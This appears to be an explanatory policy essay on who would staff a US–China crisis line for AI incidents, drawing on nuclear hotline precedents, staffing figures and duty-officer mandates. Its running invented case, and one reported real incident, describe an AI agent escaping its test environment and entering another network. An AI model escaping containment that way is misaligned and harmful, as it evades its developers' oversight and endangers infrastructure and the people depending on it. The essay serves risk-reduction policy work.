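# Who would answer an AI crisis call between governments: staff, messages, translation, tests and technical experts

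## What an AI crisis line is and what governments have agreed

A crisis line is a standing channel between governments for urgent messages, by voice, text or both. The equipment, the address and the people at each end are in place before anything goes wrong. The best-known example is the line between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Governments have since opened other lines for military and cyber emergencies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents, meaning single events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour threatens serious harm and needs an urgent response. As of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would answer it.

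A crisis line differs from a standing dialogue, a routine incident report and a phone call between leaders. A standing dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings to which delegations bring an agenda and prepared positions. It is a natural place to design a crisis line, but months may pass between rounds, so it is unsuited to urgent warnings. A company or agency writes an incident report after the event, often once the danger is over, and sends it to a regulator or a register so that analysts can look for patterns. A week's delay in reporting usually does little harm. A phone call between leaders is fast once it starts and carries great authority, but aides have to arrange it, interpreters and briefers have to join, and the call itself makes the event a political matter.

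A crisis line works below that level. Officials can use it while the facts are still uncertain, and much of what they send over it consists of notifications, which are short factual messages to another government that an incident has happened or may have happened. In practice the kinds of contact overlap, because notification of a serious enough incident leads to a call between leaders, and someone writes the incident report afterwards.

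### The seven steps of a call

In an invented case, an AI agent (a program that can take actions on computers by itself) gets out of its test environment at a company in state A. At 02:00 local time, engineers find it inside the network of an electricity operator in state B. They cannot tell what it is trying to do. State B's government has traced the agent's traffic back to the company, and it calls state A.

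The escape in the invented case is plausible. A paper on the US–China talks published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy cites an incident in which an agent from OpenAI, the American developer, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike that incident, the invented case also involves a border and a power grid.

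Seven things now have to happen in state A.

1. Receive. The call or message arrives, and the duty officer, the person on shift, notices it and picks up. Equipment can ring or flash, and that is all it can do if the room is empty.
2. Authenticate. The duty officer makes sure that the caller really speaks for state B's government. This is the step where equipment helps most, because an encrypted circuit with a fixed terminal at each end shows where a message came from. It does not show that the person at the far terminal had permission to send it, so the officer may still want to check a name or call back.
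3. Translate. Software can produce a draft in seconds. Somebody who knows both languages and the subject has to catch the word that a general translator would get wrong.
4. Assess. Is the agent really the company's? Can it copy itself? Could it cut the power, and how soon? Answering takes people who understand AI agents, people who understand electricity networks, and almost certainly a conversation with the company.
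5. Route. The duty officer works out who needs to know and wakes them: the company's head of security, the national AI institute (the government body that tests advanced AI models), one or two ministries, perhaps the head of government's office. A database can hold the phone numbers. Someone has to choose among them, and someone has to have kept them up to date.
6. Decide. A person with authority chooses whether to order the company to cut the agent off, what technical detail to hand over, and whether to admit that the agent came from state A at all.
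7. Reply. The circuit carries the answer back in an instant, once a person has drafted it and another has approved it.

These steps do not always happen in order. A duty officer with permission can send a holding reply ("message received, we are checking, next contact at 03:00") straight after authentication, and assessment usually raises questions that must be translated and sent back to the caller. Equipment handles most of the authentication and nearly all of the transmission. One person must be awake to receive the message, and people are also needed to assess it, route it, decide on a response and translate anything important.

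Effort is therefore better spent on making experts easy to reach than on improving the circuit. Suppose the first three steps take fifteen minutes, and finding somebody who can say whether the agent is dangerous takes another three hours. An expert who answers her phone would save most of those three hours, while a better circuit would save a few seconds.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

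At a US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this a mismatch. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

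US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The discussion did not cover export controls on AI chips, the most contentious AI issue between the two countries. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Formally at least, trade negotiators were therefore the first to handle the subject. The two presidents had a deal by the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, so the public part of the process took five days from proposal to agreement.

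Each government issued its own text. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is a list that the State Council and the foreign ministry both published, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from Washington and Beijing together. They match almost clause for clause. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, both set a time for its next exchange, and both add one sentence on the crisis line: in the American version, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the White House's name for what the Chinese text calls AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) has the White House saying that both leaders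 accepted it.)

The American and Chinese texts differ slightly on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported it that way. The Chinese text has "in November 2026", so an October meeting would fit only the American wording. Neither side gave a date for the crisis line itself.

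That one sentence is too vague to support firm conclusions about the channel. "A bilateral communication channel" could mean an encrypted circuit with a staffed room at each end, or two officials who have each other's email addresses. ChinaTechNews.com's headline compared the channel to a nuclear hotline, which may turn out to be right, but nothing in the official wording supports the comparison yet. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the channel and the dialogue together under item seven.

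After the eight items on that list, China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". So China treats the AI channel and military crisis communication as separate undertakings. The invented case could belong to either. A foreign program inside an electricity network would look much like the start of a military cyber operation until someone showed otherwise, so state B's officials would have to choose a line before they knew which kind of event they were dealing with.

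### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent returned to the subject in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the passage on AI. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The dialogue as a whole was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

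This improves on the September sentence because the channel now has a function (alerts), a rough speed (promptly) and a rough threshold (serious). The exchange on testing could also help, since officials who know how the other country tests its models will more quickly understand a warning about a failed test.

The phrase "its models" also narrows the channel, perhaps by accident. On the most natural reading, each government warns the other about models from its own companies. In the invented case, that means state A calls state B. But state A's government may not know that anything has escaped, and the call that comes is a question from state B, the victim. Bessent's description does not obviously include such a call. Either side seems unlikely to refuse it, but the duty officer might have instructions for sending and receiving warnings and none for answering an accusation.

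It is harder to tell which government should report an incident when it involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal group in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, it is not clear that China should report the incident, or that Beijing would hear of it first. Brookings listed the approach to open-source models among the issues the dialogue needs to address, along with who should take part.

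### What the two governments left open

A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The alert threshold and response time are also unspecified, so most of what a working crisis line needs beyond a promise is still missing.

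The two governments have not publicly named an agency or office to staff the channel at either end, or said what hours it would be staffed. Nothing they have published requires it to be staffed around the clock.

The threshold so far is just the word "serious". When state B's engineers find the agent, it has broken nothing. One government might consider the escape alone serious, while another might wait for a blackout, or at least for evidence that the agent could cause one. If state A applies the higher threshold, state B gets no warning and finds out from its own engineers. A very low threshold is also a problem, because officials who receive an alert for every odd test result will soon stop hurrying to read them.

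"Promptly" sets no specific deadline for sending an alert, and nobody has said whether the time is counted from when the company notices the problem, when it tells its government, or when the government is sure. Those moments could be days apart. The word also applies only to sending an alert. Neither government has published any commitment on how soon the recipient must acknowledge one or send a useful answer.

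After the first message, state B will want to question the company's engineers, see the agent's activity logs, and hear when state A believes the agent is off. State A will want to know whether state B plans to go public or to tell a third country whose network the agent may also have reached. Without an agreed next step, an alert alone could even make things worse, because state B would learn that a foreign program was inside its grid without learning anything that made an attack seem less likely.

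### The November round

The dialogue round due in November was the obvious place to settle some of this, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said beforehand that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, would advance the dialogue, so one or both governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised round.

That meeting took place on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported no separate dialogue session and no step towards the incident channel. The leaders agreed to map out an action plan for the overall relationship, which could in principle cover the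 channel, but Xinhua did not describe the plan's contents.

American and third-party accounts give a little more detail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and added that Trump described a discussion of superintelligence that did not go into a definition. Agreeing to guardrails would be a shift for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add them for fear of losing the American lead, as The Straits Times reported. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, the Chinese account does not contain the phrase, and it is not clear what the guardrails are. Bessent's remarks to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November are better attested. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military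 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the remarks). This commitment covers how each military makes its own decisions and does not require either state to staff its end of the crisis line.

None of the outcomes reported from Shenzhen fills any of the four gaps. The two presidents' next chance to fill them is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where both governments expect their fourth meeting of 2026.

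## Round-the-clock duty and the authority to speak

If Washington and Beijing promise to staff the AI line around the clock, they will have agreed that someone will answer, but not what that person may say. In the invented case, state A might have a duty officer at work at 02:00 who has orders to tell foreigners nothing until her superiors arrive at eight. Or it might have an official with full authority over AI incidents who is asleep with his phone off. State B would learn nothing in either case. The governments that set up the older nuclear lines faced both problems and dealt with them separately.

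### Who sits at the Moscow–Washington hotline

The American end of the hotline is in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. According to Electrospaces (2012), a website about government communications, six two-person teams take turns at the terminal in eight-hour shifts. A commissioned officer who serves as Presidential Translator leads each team, so a message in Russian never has to wait for an interpreter to arrive. The general or admiral in charge of the command center commands the routine shifts. Translation has been part of the job from the start. The US Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* describes the work of a translator named Nordin, who served from September 1963 to February 1966 and translated Moscow's messages from Russian into English.

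The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified memo to the president's national security adviser, gives the fullest account of what happens to a message. When a message arrived from Moscow, the command center's deputy director for operations first told the senior watch officer in the White House Situation Room. The translators sent a copy over as soon as they finished, which usually took about ten minutes for official messages. The memo describes how the Moscow terminal got messages to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, as unknown, though experience suggested that it was extremely fast.

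Sending was more tightly controlled. The president had to approve every outgoing message, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. The deputy director for operations then had to contact the Situation Room and confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. After that, the message could go out in as little as five minutes.

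The hotline's terminal staff can receive, translate, route and transmit messages, but they have almost no authority of their own. This works because the hotline connects heads of government, and the White House can reach the president at all hours. An agency that handles AI incidents is unlikely to have a comparable way to reach its own head at 02:00. If it copied the hotline's rota without the same access to its leadership, it would receive messages quickly but have nobody available with the authority to answer them.

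### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) works at a lower level of government and carries far more traffic. It grew out of a 1983 proposal by a working group under US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The group wanted centers in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident, keep the two sides in touch during an act of nuclear terrorism, and host talks on nuclear doctrine. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the superpowers agreed in 1987 only to a secure channel for the notifications that other treaties require. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of cutting the plan down, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters.

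The US State Department's text of the 1987 agreement that created the centers has very little on staffing. The two sides each open a center in their own capital and staff it "as they deem appropriate". Moscow put its center in the defence ministry and Washington chose the State Department, so soldiers in Moscow have dealt with a diplomatic office in Washington from the beginning.

The United States decided the remaining details on its own. A White House (1988) directive made the State Department responsible for a 24-hour watch at the new center. The president approves the center's director, who holds the rank of assistant secretary. A State Department official handles day-to-day management, with a military officer from the Department of Defense as deputy. The directive also ruled out any role for the center in crisis management.

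The watch runs in three eight-hour shifts. According to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, watch officers handle the messages and communications specialists run the terminal. A watch officer qualified in Russian is always on duty. The department calls this a treaty requirement, but the 1987 agreement contains no such clause, so it probably comes from one of the later treaties that the center serves. Officers follow written procedures, which support staff update with other agencies. They normally translate an incoming notification and then distribute it. If it is urgent, they telephone the military and intelligence agencies that need it, over a secure line if necessary, and send the written version afterwards.

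Only a handful of officers were on duty at the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center when TIME visited in 2023. The center was then serving 13 treaties and agreements with Russia and more than 50 other partners. Its officers have worked in six languages, according to the US State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Gamberini (2024) notes in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC) at the Department of State* that the center's subjects now include international cyber incidents. Of the subjects listed, these are the closest to an AI agent loose in a foreign network.

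### Warning points and competent authorities

Civil nuclear emergencies require specialist knowledge that arms control notifications mostly do not. A missile launch notice is a routine form about a planned event, and a trained watch officer can process it without knowing much about rockets. After a report of a radioactive release, specialists have to work out what was released, where the wind will carry it and whether people downwind should stay indoors. Few countries can afford to keep these specialists at a desk every night for an accident that may never happen.

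For nuclear accidents, governments divide this work between two offices. The legal basis is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Each state names its competent authorities and a point of contact, which must be available continuously. The IAEA calls this contact the "national warning point". The competent authority is the office that needs to understand radiation.

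Austria, for example, has no nuclear power plants but still maintains notification and assistance arrangements, including bilateral agreements with ten countries. Its warning point is the Federal Situation Centre in the interior ministry, according to HERCA (2024), an association of European radiation protection authorities. Its competent authority is the radiation protection division of the climate action ministry. The situation centre presumably stays open all night anyway, for floods and missing persons, so it needs little more than training and a list of telephone numbers to receive nuclear warnings.

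The US State Department has divided the work the same way for crises of every kind. Its Watch is always staffed, and gathers breaking news and relays it to senior officials. Its crisis management officers, who plan evacuations and launch task forces, work ordinary hours and are on call the rest of the time (The Foreign Service Journal, 2003).

The weak point is the handover from the office that receives a message to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists were preparing to launch a research rocket, and they notified the Russian foreign ministry beforehand through the established procedure. The notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian early warning crews saw a rocket they could not explain, President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases that control nuclear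 weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have got through if it had gone to the Russian NRRC, which is inside the defence ministry. That is plausible but not certain, because the cause of the failure is still unknown.

An AI line could divide the work in the same way. State A's duty officer would need to know which specialist to wake, but not how an AI agent copies itself. She would also need working phone numbers and a rule that her job isn't finished until the specialist confirms receiving the message, so sending an email would not be enough. The IAEA keeps contact details in a separate, unpublished attachment to its emergency manual. This is a sensible precaution, because hoaxers could use a published list to call people at night.

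### How many people one chair takes

Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people if each works 40 of the week's 168 hours (168 ÷ 40) and nobody is ever ill, on leave or in training. If those absences take up a quarter of everyone's time, each person spends 30 hours a week on shift, and the post takes 5.6 people (168 ÷ 30).

In practice that means six people, which leaves almost no slack once handovers are counted. If each officer stays half an hour to brief the next, three handovers a day add 10.5 hours a week. The post then needs 178.5 ÷ 30 = 5.95 people, so a single resignation leaves the rota short.

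An interpreter who must be in the room at all hours is a second post and costs the same again. So is an AI specialist. Without any allowance for handovers, the numbers are these:

| Posts filled at all hours | People at 40 hours a week | With a quarter of their time lost | People to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Duty officer and interpreter | 8.4 | 11.2 | 12 |
| Duty officer, interpreter and AI specialist | 12.6 | 16.8 | 17 |

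The Pentagon's rota uses six teams of two, or twelve people for two posts, the same number as in the second row. Each team covers 28 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 30 per cent of the time for everything else, slightly more than the quarter assumed here.

A government can save a post by hiring duty officers who speak the other side's language, as the NRRC does with Russian. On a US–China line, that would bring each end back down to six people. However, an officer alone on shift cannot translate a long message while also calling the ministries and waking the specialist. A second person on shift avoids this. Staffing also grows quickly when each extra language needs its own speaker at all hours. TIME reported that the NRRC has been experimenting with machine translation in case it reaches the limit of the languages it can staff around the clock.

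Keeping an AI specialist on shift around the clock is harder to justify. The line might carry only a few real alerts a year, and specialists are more useful in other work than waiting for one. Six specialists could instead keep their ordinary jobs and each be on call one week in six. This works only if the duty officer can do something useful before the specialist calls back.

The cheapest choice is to copy Austria and give the line to an operations centre that is already open all night. That adds no posts, but every officer on the rota has to know the procedure. With four alerts a year and six officers, each officer would handle one about every eighteen months, which is too rarely to stay in practice. A nervous officer who has never taken such a call will want to ask permission for everything. A short written statement of what she may say would help her more than another colleague in the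 room.

### The argument for a mandate

A mandate is what a duty officer may say or do without first asking a superior. The case for giving her one runs as follows:

1. An early reply is most of what makes the line valuable.
2. A duty officer without a mandate can acknowledge a message and do nothing more.
3. Therefore a government has to authorise some replies in advance.

The first premise is strong when the message conveys facts. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes how messages sometimes took many hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and how President John F. Kennedy's advisers were at one point guessing at Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters. State B is in a similar position in its first hour, when it must decide whether to disconnect part of its power grid and whether to treat the intrusion as an attack. If it hears at noon that the agent's intrusion was an accident,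 it may already have done both.

The case for speed is weaker when a message goes beyond facts. Miller warns that speed can be harmful when haste is the danger, or when some vagueness would let a government back down without embarrassment. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, leaders on the hotline moved so fast that they took no account of an important meeting between their own diplomats, because reports of it came by slower channels. An early explanation of what has happened is nearly always useful, but a position on who is to blame can usually wait until morning.

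The second premise is nearly true by definition, though a bare acknowledgement has some value. State B then knows that its message arrived and that a person has read it, but still knows nothing about the agent.

The conclusion does not quite follow from these two premises, because an early reply is also possible if the superior is reachable, which is how the hotline works. The argument also needs the premise that nobody with authority can be on the phone within minutes. For an AI agency this is probably true on most nights, but the agency could shorten the wait by putting a senior official on call. Advance authorisation would then matter mainly until that official picks up, perhaps for the first half hour. A cautious ministry might accept this narrower claim.

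The NRRC shows that governments will approve a type of message in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe its notifications as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that no one more senior has to be called each time one goes out. But the watch officers have little discretion. The agencies responsible for the missiles draft the notifications, the officers check them against the agreed format and the treaty, and other staff review them before the center sends them.

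On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level and wanted Moscow to know why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a short message through the NRRC with the assurance "This is not directed at Russia". Because the center was staffed, the message could go out at once. No treaty had foreseen such a message, but Armitage was senior enough to give the assurance.

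AI incidents make advance approval harder because the government often does not hold the facts. States use the NRRC to report on their own weapons, but frontier AI is in private hands, as Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only when the companies involved reported them. A duty officer may therefore have permission to pass on confirmed facts but have none to share.

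Even so, a modest mandate would let her do more than send a holding reply with a fixed time for the next contact. She could also say which offices she has alerted, ask for the details a specialist will want, and pass on whatever the competent authority has confirmed and cleared for release. She should set a time for the next contact and keep to it even if she has no news, because otherwise the other side could receive an acknowledgement and then hear nothing more.

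The hardest item is where the agent came from. By 02:40 the company may have confirmed that the agent is its own. State B wants this fact most, but confirming it is also an admission. State A would do better to settle in advance how it will handle this than to start the debate at 02:40. It could decide that it will always confirm the agent's origin once the company has, or it could leave the decision to the senior official on call, with twenty minutes to make it.

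A duty officer could also say too much too early. During the 1967 war, President Lyndon Johnson passed on information over the hotline that Israel had stopped military action in Syria, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that events did not bear this out. Miller observes that a president who seemed either uninformed or insincere was unlikely to build confidence. Johnson made this mistake with the whole government behind him, so a duty officer with one engineer on the phone could make it too. Her mandate should allow her to say that she does not know yet.

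### Forty-eight hours' notice and two unanswered calls

US–China lines are a hard test for this argument. The Defense Telephone Link (DTL), which connects the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under such a rule, if state B asked for a call at 02:00 on Monday, it could not talk until 02:00 on Wednesday, however many duty officers were available.

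The two-day rule may substitute for a mandate, since it gives a ministry enough time to choose a speaker and clear every sentence. Or it may simply reflect that the line was meant for arranged conversations between senior officials, for which two days is not unusual. Either way, a line for AI emergencies would have to drop the rule for at least the first exchange.

The unanswered calls are more troubling. Washington made them on its leaders' hotline with Beijing, which dates from 1998, a decade before the DTL. According to Karson and Koh, Beijing did not answer when Washington called after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, or after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in April 2001. Armitage said in 2001 that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. Two decades later Kurt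 Campbell, President Joe Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained that such hotlines had rung endlessly in empty rooms.

If Campbell's description is literally true, staffing the room would have made a difference. But the room may have had staff who lacked permission to speak, in which case they needed a mandate. Or the staff may have had orders not to answer.

The last possibility, that silence was a political choice, is the serious objection to everything above, because no staffing plan would have changed it. A government that wants to show anger by refusing to talk would not want a duty officer to answer promptly. Later events lend this explanation weight. China left the DTL dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, though it never formally suspended the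 line. After the Taiwan visit, China also cancelled several related military dialogues, which Karson and Koh read as part of a broader signal of displeasure.

This is not unique to China. Governments decide what to send over a crisis line, and sometimes they send nothing. Miller notes that Washington and Moscow did not use their hotline in the weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war, and that once they did, Kosygin sent a threat of military action. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, used the line to put pressure on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan.

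The best reply to the objection is that a duty officer who can only acknowledge a message and pass on facts concedes nothing by answering. A leader who takes a call has to say something, and even agreeing to talk can look like a concession. The officer can report that the message arrived at 02:03 and that engineers are looking into it, even while her government continues to express anger in public.

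Lowering the political risk of answering will not guarantee an answer. After the Belgrade bombing, Beijing had a grievance and little to gain from making the conversation easier, so lowering that risk would probably not have been enough. When an AI agent escapes, however, both states gain from a quick exchange, because the state whose grid is at risk wants information and the state where the agent started wants the other side to believe that it was an accident. The remaining obstacle may well be the political risk of answering, which a narrow mandate would lower.

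The NRRC offers some evidence that low-level contact can outlast a political break. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and in February 2023 suspended New START, the treaty under which the two centers exchanged most of their notifications. It kept staffing its center and sending notices of ballistic missile launches. The treaty expired in February 2026, and in August *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described six months without arms control between Russia and the United States. In November, Al-Sayed still described both centers as open around the clock.

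This supports the reply only in part. Russia kept staff on duty but stopped sending most of the notifications they had been there to send. It had sent 891 under New START alone in 2022, and by late 2023 officials expected its total under all agreements to settle below a tenth of the 2019 level. The channel stayed open, which is what state B needs at 02:00, but how much went through it still depended on politics.

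Russia also had 35 years of practice when the break came. China has much less, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe its government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant oversight from above. Under a mandate, Beijing would have to give up that oversight, if only for half an hour. China already has an agreement with Russia to exchange notices of missile launches, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. But those notices concern planned events, and officials can approve the contents days ahead, which they could not do with a warning about an AI agent that escaped an hour ago.

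## Diplomats, military officers, AI scientists or intelligence staff

So far the duty officer in the invented case has had no profession. State A could take her from its foreign ministry, its armed forces, its national AI institute or one of its intelligence agencies. The choice affects how much she understands when state B's message arrives, and also what state B's officials think when they learn who is answering. Roughly, and with large differences between countries, the four groups compare like this:

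| | Diplomats | Military officers | AI scientists | Intelligence staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI systems | Usually little | Uneven, best on military systems | Deep, at least on models they have tested | Wide experience as users, less on how models fail |
| Whom they can reach at night | Ministers, embassies, other ministries | Commanders and the defence minister | Engineers at AI companies | Other agencies, the leader's security advisers |
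| What they may disclose | Text that ministries have cleared | Facts about their own forces, with approval | Little about a company's model without its consent | Almost nothing until someone declassifies it |
| How the other side may read them | As routine, or as a political signal | As a sign that the event is military | As helpful, or as fishing for technical secrets | As spies |
| Round-the-clock watch | In larger ministries | Yes | None publicly known | In larger agencies |

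### What each group brings to the desk

Diplomats are the most obvious choice. They already answer messages at the American end of the NRRC, they know how the other government will interpret a sentence, and the other side expects to hear from them. But few of them could tell a runaway AI agent from an ordinary hacking tool, so a diplomat could forward state B's message to the right offices without knowing how serious the problem was.

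Military officers can quickly reach the people who command forces, and they are more credible than diplomats about what those forces are about to do. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites a reported use of the DTL in 2020, after American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any attack. The same promise from a foreign ministry would probably not have reassured the Chinese military. Ruhl also imagines an American autonomous system losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and an officer would again be the natural person to explain that this was unintentional.

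When the agent comes from a civilian company, a military officer is at a disadvantage in making the call. State B is trying to find out whether it is under attack, and a call from state A's defence ministry wrongly hints that it is.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because political shocks may disrupt military channels more easily. They disagree with Jiang less than it seems, because he is thinking of military cyber systems, while they have in mind malfunctions, thefts and misuse that could start at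 any AI company.

It is hard to judge from outside how much military officers know about AI. The Pentagon office that oversees the US military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). These vacancies leave a watch officer with fewer people in that office to ask about a misbehaving model, but they don't prove that the department as a whole is ignorant about AI.

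AI scientists are the most likely to ask the right follow-up question, and they may also know whom to call at the company. In the United States, CAISI tests major developers' models before release under agreements with them, so its staff have regular contacts at those companies. The same agreements presumably limit what its scientists may tell a foreign government. A scientist who knows from her own tests that the agent can copy itself might need the company's consent before she could warn state B.

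Intelligence staff may know things about an incident that nobody else in government does, such as whether a foreign service has noticed it. They are also heavy users of AI. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. But using AI every day does not necessarily teach staff how a model fails. State B would also reasonably assume that any question from an intelligence officer had a second purpose.

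### The argument for an AI expert on the line

The people who understand AI best are the ones without a night watch. One remedy is to put an AI expert on every shift, beside the duty officer and in direct contact with the other side. The case for it has three premises:

1. Nobody can judge a notification about an AI incident without knowledge of AI.
2. The duty officer cannot fetch that knowledge in time.
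3. The expert's presence on the line does no harm of its own.

Karson and Koh support the claim about knowledge, arguing that the existing US–China lines lack the expertise to describe an AI incident, assess its significance and avoid misreading it. The best objection is that the person who answers the call does not have to judge the incident, just as an NRRC watch officer does not have to understand rockets. The duty officer needs a checklist for acknowledging state B's message, recording it and waking the right people.

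The objection is mostly right, but deciding how many people to wake already requires judgment. Suppose one message reports that the agent has obtained an employee's password, and another that it has obtained its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The second is much worse, because an agent with its own weights might be able to run copies of itself on computers the company does not control, but the two may sound equally bad to a layperson. A well-designed list of questions would catch many such differences, but AI incidents are new enough that its designers will fail to foresee some.

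Whether the duty officer can get expert advice in time depends on how fast the incident moves. Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, have in mind cases in which a government has minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. An expert in the room could then offer some help by explaining what AI agents of that kind can usually do, but she would have little to go on except the text of the message, since the logs are at the company. If the incident unfolds over several hours, an expert at home with a phone is nearly as useful as one at a desk. The extra post is therefore worth funding mainly for incidents between these extremes, when officials could use an expert's judgment if they didn't have to find her first.

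The government largely controls how often that happens. Keeping specialists on call at home would cut the search from hours to perhaps fifteen minutes, and would cost far less than staffing another post around the clock. A government that finds this premise convincing should therefore try on-call specialists first, to see whether the premise still holds.

The weakest claim is that an expert does no harm. Every extra reader of a message is another person who can talk about it, and AI scientists often have former colleagues at the companies involved. Keeping scientists off the line would not have prevented the best-known leak about a US–Russian cyber exchange, though, because it came from a senior intelligence official. In December 2016 the official told NBC News that a recent warning to Moscow had been "muddled" and had drawn no bright line. The blogger emptywheel, in *One day after senior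 intelligence official leaks details of Red Phone call* (2016), was alarmed that anyone would leak criticism of such an exchange. Russia cut back communications with the United States a day after the leak, although the timing does not establish that the leak was the cause.

Suspicion of intelligence gathering is harder to resolve, because a good technical question reveals information. If state A's expert asks whether the agent hid its traffic in a particular way, state B learns that state A's models may be able to do it, and state A learns from the answer what state B's defenders can detect. Activity logs that help a grid operator find the agent could also help a rival developer work out how the company built it. Karson and Koh would exclude intelligence exchange and attribution (saying who is responsible) from their channel, but the recipient could still study whatever arrives.

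Suspicion does not have to prevent an agreement. In June 2013, Washington and Moscow announced new cyber links for sharing information about malware and hacking incidents. Just then, a document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, suggested that the US National Security Agency had monitored the phone conversations of Dmitry Medvedev in 2009, when he was Russia's president, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The fear of a (cyber) Cold War acknowledged by a new hotline*. The links still went ahead, but details of an advanced AI model would be much more valuable than the information they were set up to carry.

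An expert can also slow down the reply. She may want to see the logs before she approves a sentence about what the agent is doing, and a cautious ministry may hold back the whole message until she is satisfied. The ministry can avoid this delay by sending the first message without waiting for her and sending the technical detail separately.

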